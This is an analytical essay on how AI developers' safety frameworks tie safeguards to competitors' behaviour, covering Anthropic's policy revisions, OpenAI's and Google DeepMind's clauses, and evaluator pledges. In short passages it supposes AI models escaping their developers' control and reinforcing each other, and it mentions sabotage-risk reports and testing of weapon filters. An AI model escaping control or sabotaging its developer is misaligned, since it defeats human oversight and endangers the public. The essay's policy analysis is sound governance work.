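No regulator limits how much business a careful AI developer can lose, and several developers have instead made parts of their safety policies depend on what competitors do. Such clauses let a firm lower its safeguards, or require it to raise them, in response to other firms' actions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks included comparisons with other companies' models in them, though some did so only by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

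### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception. It "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and urge the US government to act.

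OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison.

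In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, but still argued that certain measures would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is true of some measures. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a company with weak security, Google's stronger security does little good. But a filter that stops Google's model from giving dangerous medical advice protects Google's users whatever other companies do.

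| Clause | What triggers it | What the company may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
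| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards | Add no meaningful risk, tell the public, stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Adjust its security level | None comparable |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed these clauses since. Google updated its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its own.

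Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger, under which a Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. An attacker could use either one, so neither is necessary for the attack, and read literally, the definition makes neither critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

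### When a rival's carelessness makes a safeguard pointless

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a baseline. Other industries use the idea too. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline is good current practice, but the least careful company with a comparable model can set the baseline under the AI clauses. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

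Still, a rival's carelessness can make a safeguard pointless. For deliberate misuse, this happens only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to attack computer networks using AI. A rival's unfiltered model gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of success, while a careful firm's equally capable model gives them 0.1 per cent because of its filters. If all 100 use the rival's model, there will be one successful attack a year on average, and the careful firm could remove its filters without changing that.

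Now suppose 40 of the 100 stay with the careful firm's model, because they already have accounts or don't know that the other model is easier to misuse. The expected number of successes is 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.64. If the careful firm removes its filters, the number rises to 1, an increase of 56 per cent. The firm would cause that increase even though its model would be no easier to misuse than one already on sale.

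Williams and colleagues question whether attackers know about the weaker model and can easily switch to it. They also think attackers would probably gain something from using both models, since one might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it.

A firm also has to know a lot about its rival before it can use such a clause properly. Anthropic could not tell in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it has much less access to other companies' models. Published test results may come from different methods or exaggerate what a model can do. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A tester can see that a model answered a dangerous question, but not whether the company noticed and closed the account afterward. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, which could help, but the frameworks don't explain how to make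 these comparisons.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

The argument for matching a careless rival fails for harms a model does to its own users, because the rival's carelessness doesn't make a firm's own safeguards less useful. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious case of harmful medical advice per 100,000 users a year, and strong safeguards to one per million. A careless firm with 100 million users causes 1,000 cases a year, while a careful firm with 300 million causes 300. If the careful firm adopts its rival's safeguards, its own cases rise to 3,000 and the total rises from 1,300 to 4,000.

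The same applies if a model might escape its developer's control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, a second, independent model with the same chance raises the risk of at least one escape to 1.99 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which could more than double the danger.

A clause limited to misuse that attackers could easily carry out with another model would therefore be much easier to defend than a general one. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could work this way, if OpenAI assessed each kind of harm separately and honestly. But OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully", so outsiders would have trouble showing that its assessment was wrong.

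### How standards slip in small steps

If every firm measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible one can set the level for all. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, when one firm drops its safeguards and others follow. It could also happen gradually, as each firm makes changes that seem too small to matter. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of this kind of "risk creep."

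Suppose each firm considers a 5 per cent increase in total risk acceptable. If three firms each made one such increase a quarter, total risk would more than double in 15 months (1.05^15 is about 2.08), yet each firm could truthfully report that it had never made a large change.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer should limit the slide, but only if OpenAI knows how protective that developer is. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 per cent of attacks and a rival's stop 95 per cent, but OpenAI can see only some of the rival's safeguards and estimates 90 per cent. OpenAI lowers its own figure to 91 per cent, believing it is still ahead. The rival has made the same promise and also underestimates by five points, so it puts OpenAI's filters at 86 per cent and lowers its own to 87.

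Both firms followed the rule in good faith, yet attacks now get past their filters 9 and 13 per cent of the time instead of 1 and 5. Overestimating a rival's safeguards wouldn't cancel this out, because a firm that does so leaves its own alone. Williams and colleagues expect firms to underestimate their rivals more often, since bias and competitive pressure push them that way. OpenAI's duty to announce any change is one of the most useful parts of the clause because it gives the rival a chance to correct the mistake.

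A company that relied on such a clause could also have trouble in court. Williams and colleagues compare the company to the owner of one of five asbestos mines where the same worker has spent time. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. An AI developer that had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would be in a particularly poor position, because it could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

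### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic never used its 2024 clause and instead rewrote the whole policy. It had presented the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the firm that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

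The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. The plan and the recommendation differ much more for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal such a model or cause a catastrophe with it, which would probably require roughly Security Level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic's own plan for these models consists mainly of security research, closer monitoring of its AI development, better tests and a published report.

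Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal if every firm promises to match the others. If they all start with weak safeguards, they can keep their promises forever without improving anything, whereas they would have no reason to lower safeguards that were strong from the start.

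Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains three promises that depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
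- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release.

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition here. It means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Until a model reaches that level, only the promise about better safeguards applies.

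None of the three promises requires a delay in the case that most worried Anthropic. If four competitors have highly capable models and just one of them is careless, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't say when.

Anthropic also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some used only inside the company, and in it Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic believes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and defends its own decision partly by pointing to its rivals, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to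 warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

These rules would make it much easier to examine the reasoning that GovAI criticised, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may add. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk.

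### The roadmap and its deadlines

Many of the commitments that Anthropic once tied to releases now have a counterpart in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress. Missing a goal does not delay a model's release. The table combines the current list from Anthropic (2026) with the record of earlier goals in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

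| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported as done on 2 April |
| Work out the needs and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly met, with little work on physical security |
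| Prototype to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Reported as done on 8 July |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated system that finds holes in filters better than outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Open |
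| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic says it has met most of the goals that have come due. It postponed the work on the secure research environment ten days before the deadline, saying it had moved people to a security project it considered more valuable. It fell short on the checks of Claude's principles because it tested its own arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It had also planned to check a sample of its training data routinely, but stopped because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That may have been a sensible decision about staff time, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

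Only one completed goal had a clear numerical result. Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had competed for rewards to get past its biological weapons filters. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks to months. This is impressive, but it measures how well Anthropic can find holes in its filters, not how many remain. Anthropic could turn it into a measurable safety target by promising that, before a filter is released, the system will get past it in no more than, say, one in 100 attempts.

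The dates also leave a possible gap between capability and security. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but it has given itself until July to finish the broad security improvements. The old policy would have required Anthropic to delay a model until the required security was in place.

### A promise withdrawn when it began to bind?

Many people had understood Anthropic's old policy as a firm promise to pause, and some critics recalled Anthropic employees telling them it was binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct this impression, although the policy had always contained an escape clause in a footnote. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the confusion. The more serious charge is that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive.

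The timing gives this some support. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous version, so the public did get the analysis for that model.

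Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so it can't simply have been a reaction to Opus 4.6. But in defending the change, he largely concedes that the promise was about to constrain Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing its higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no realistic way to reach the required security by then without a pause that might last for years.

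He argues that such a pause would have done more harm than good, because some companies close behind would have used it to overtake Anthropic, and Anthropic would have looked alarmist rather than persuasive in the current political climate. He also thinks that difficult but achievable goals motivate staff, as with the filters against biological weapons, and that impossible ones add to the pressure to declare that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

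Williams and Freund agree that no company can solve this problem alone, but they see more value in a pause. If Anthropic had stopped work because it thought its own models were too dangerous, the expense would have made that a believable warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company keeps selling the model won't have the same effect.

No evidence settles which of them is right about how governments and rivals would react. Karnofsky's argument is stronger against an automatic pause than against any pause at all. He accepts that there may be times when Anthropic should stop alone, but doubts that anyone can reliably define them in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but every company is free to do that. The old promise was useful because others could expect Anthropic to keep it,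 or at least embarrass the company if it didn't.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He writes that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for safety but also decides what counts as a good argument. He is right about releases, where Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The objection is weaker for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic must maintain whatever its rivals do and which outsiders can partly test.

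Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, because a company that relied on the escape clause would be tempted to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They value the Risk Reports and the roadmap, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

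This seems fair. Anthropic's explanation is a good reason not to promise a pause of unlimited length, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't promise a short one or a fixed security budget. Either would have been a far smaller burden than the open-ended pause Karnofsky feared.

Williams and Freund also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Decoder reports that he called for compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk.

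### The evaluator pledges

Amodei returned to the problem on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in, but the other two proposals need other companies and governments to act too.

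It is sensible for one firm to open itself to evaluators before its rivals do. Anthropic says it will give evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. This takes staff time and exposes some secrets, but it needn't delay a release by much, so the firm risks losing few customers and, as in the two-firm example, can act alone. Evaluators could also make a promise to match a rival more workable. An organisation with access to both Anthropic and OpenAI could judge whose safeguards were stronger, so neither company would have to guess.

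Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported that month. This is some evidence that a firm can lead by example, since OpenAI had no legal duty to follow and responded much faster than companies had copied Anthropic's first framework. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, and offering access to evaluators was an easy way to reassure people. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right", but the post didn't commit xAI to anything. Zuckerberg rejected the call for a coordinated slowdown.

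The example has so far worked for a step that companies can take separately. It is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would match a promise to delay a valuable model, because OpenAI would have to give up far more.

It is also unclear whether either company has carried out its pledge. On 19 October, Anthropic described the commitment as recent and gave itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, but its roadmap had no date for the evaluators to start. The external auditors promised under the White House accord may see much less than evaluators working inside the company. Outsiders could check whether the two pledges matched if Anthropic and OpenAI each published who their evaluators were, when they started and what they were allowed to see.
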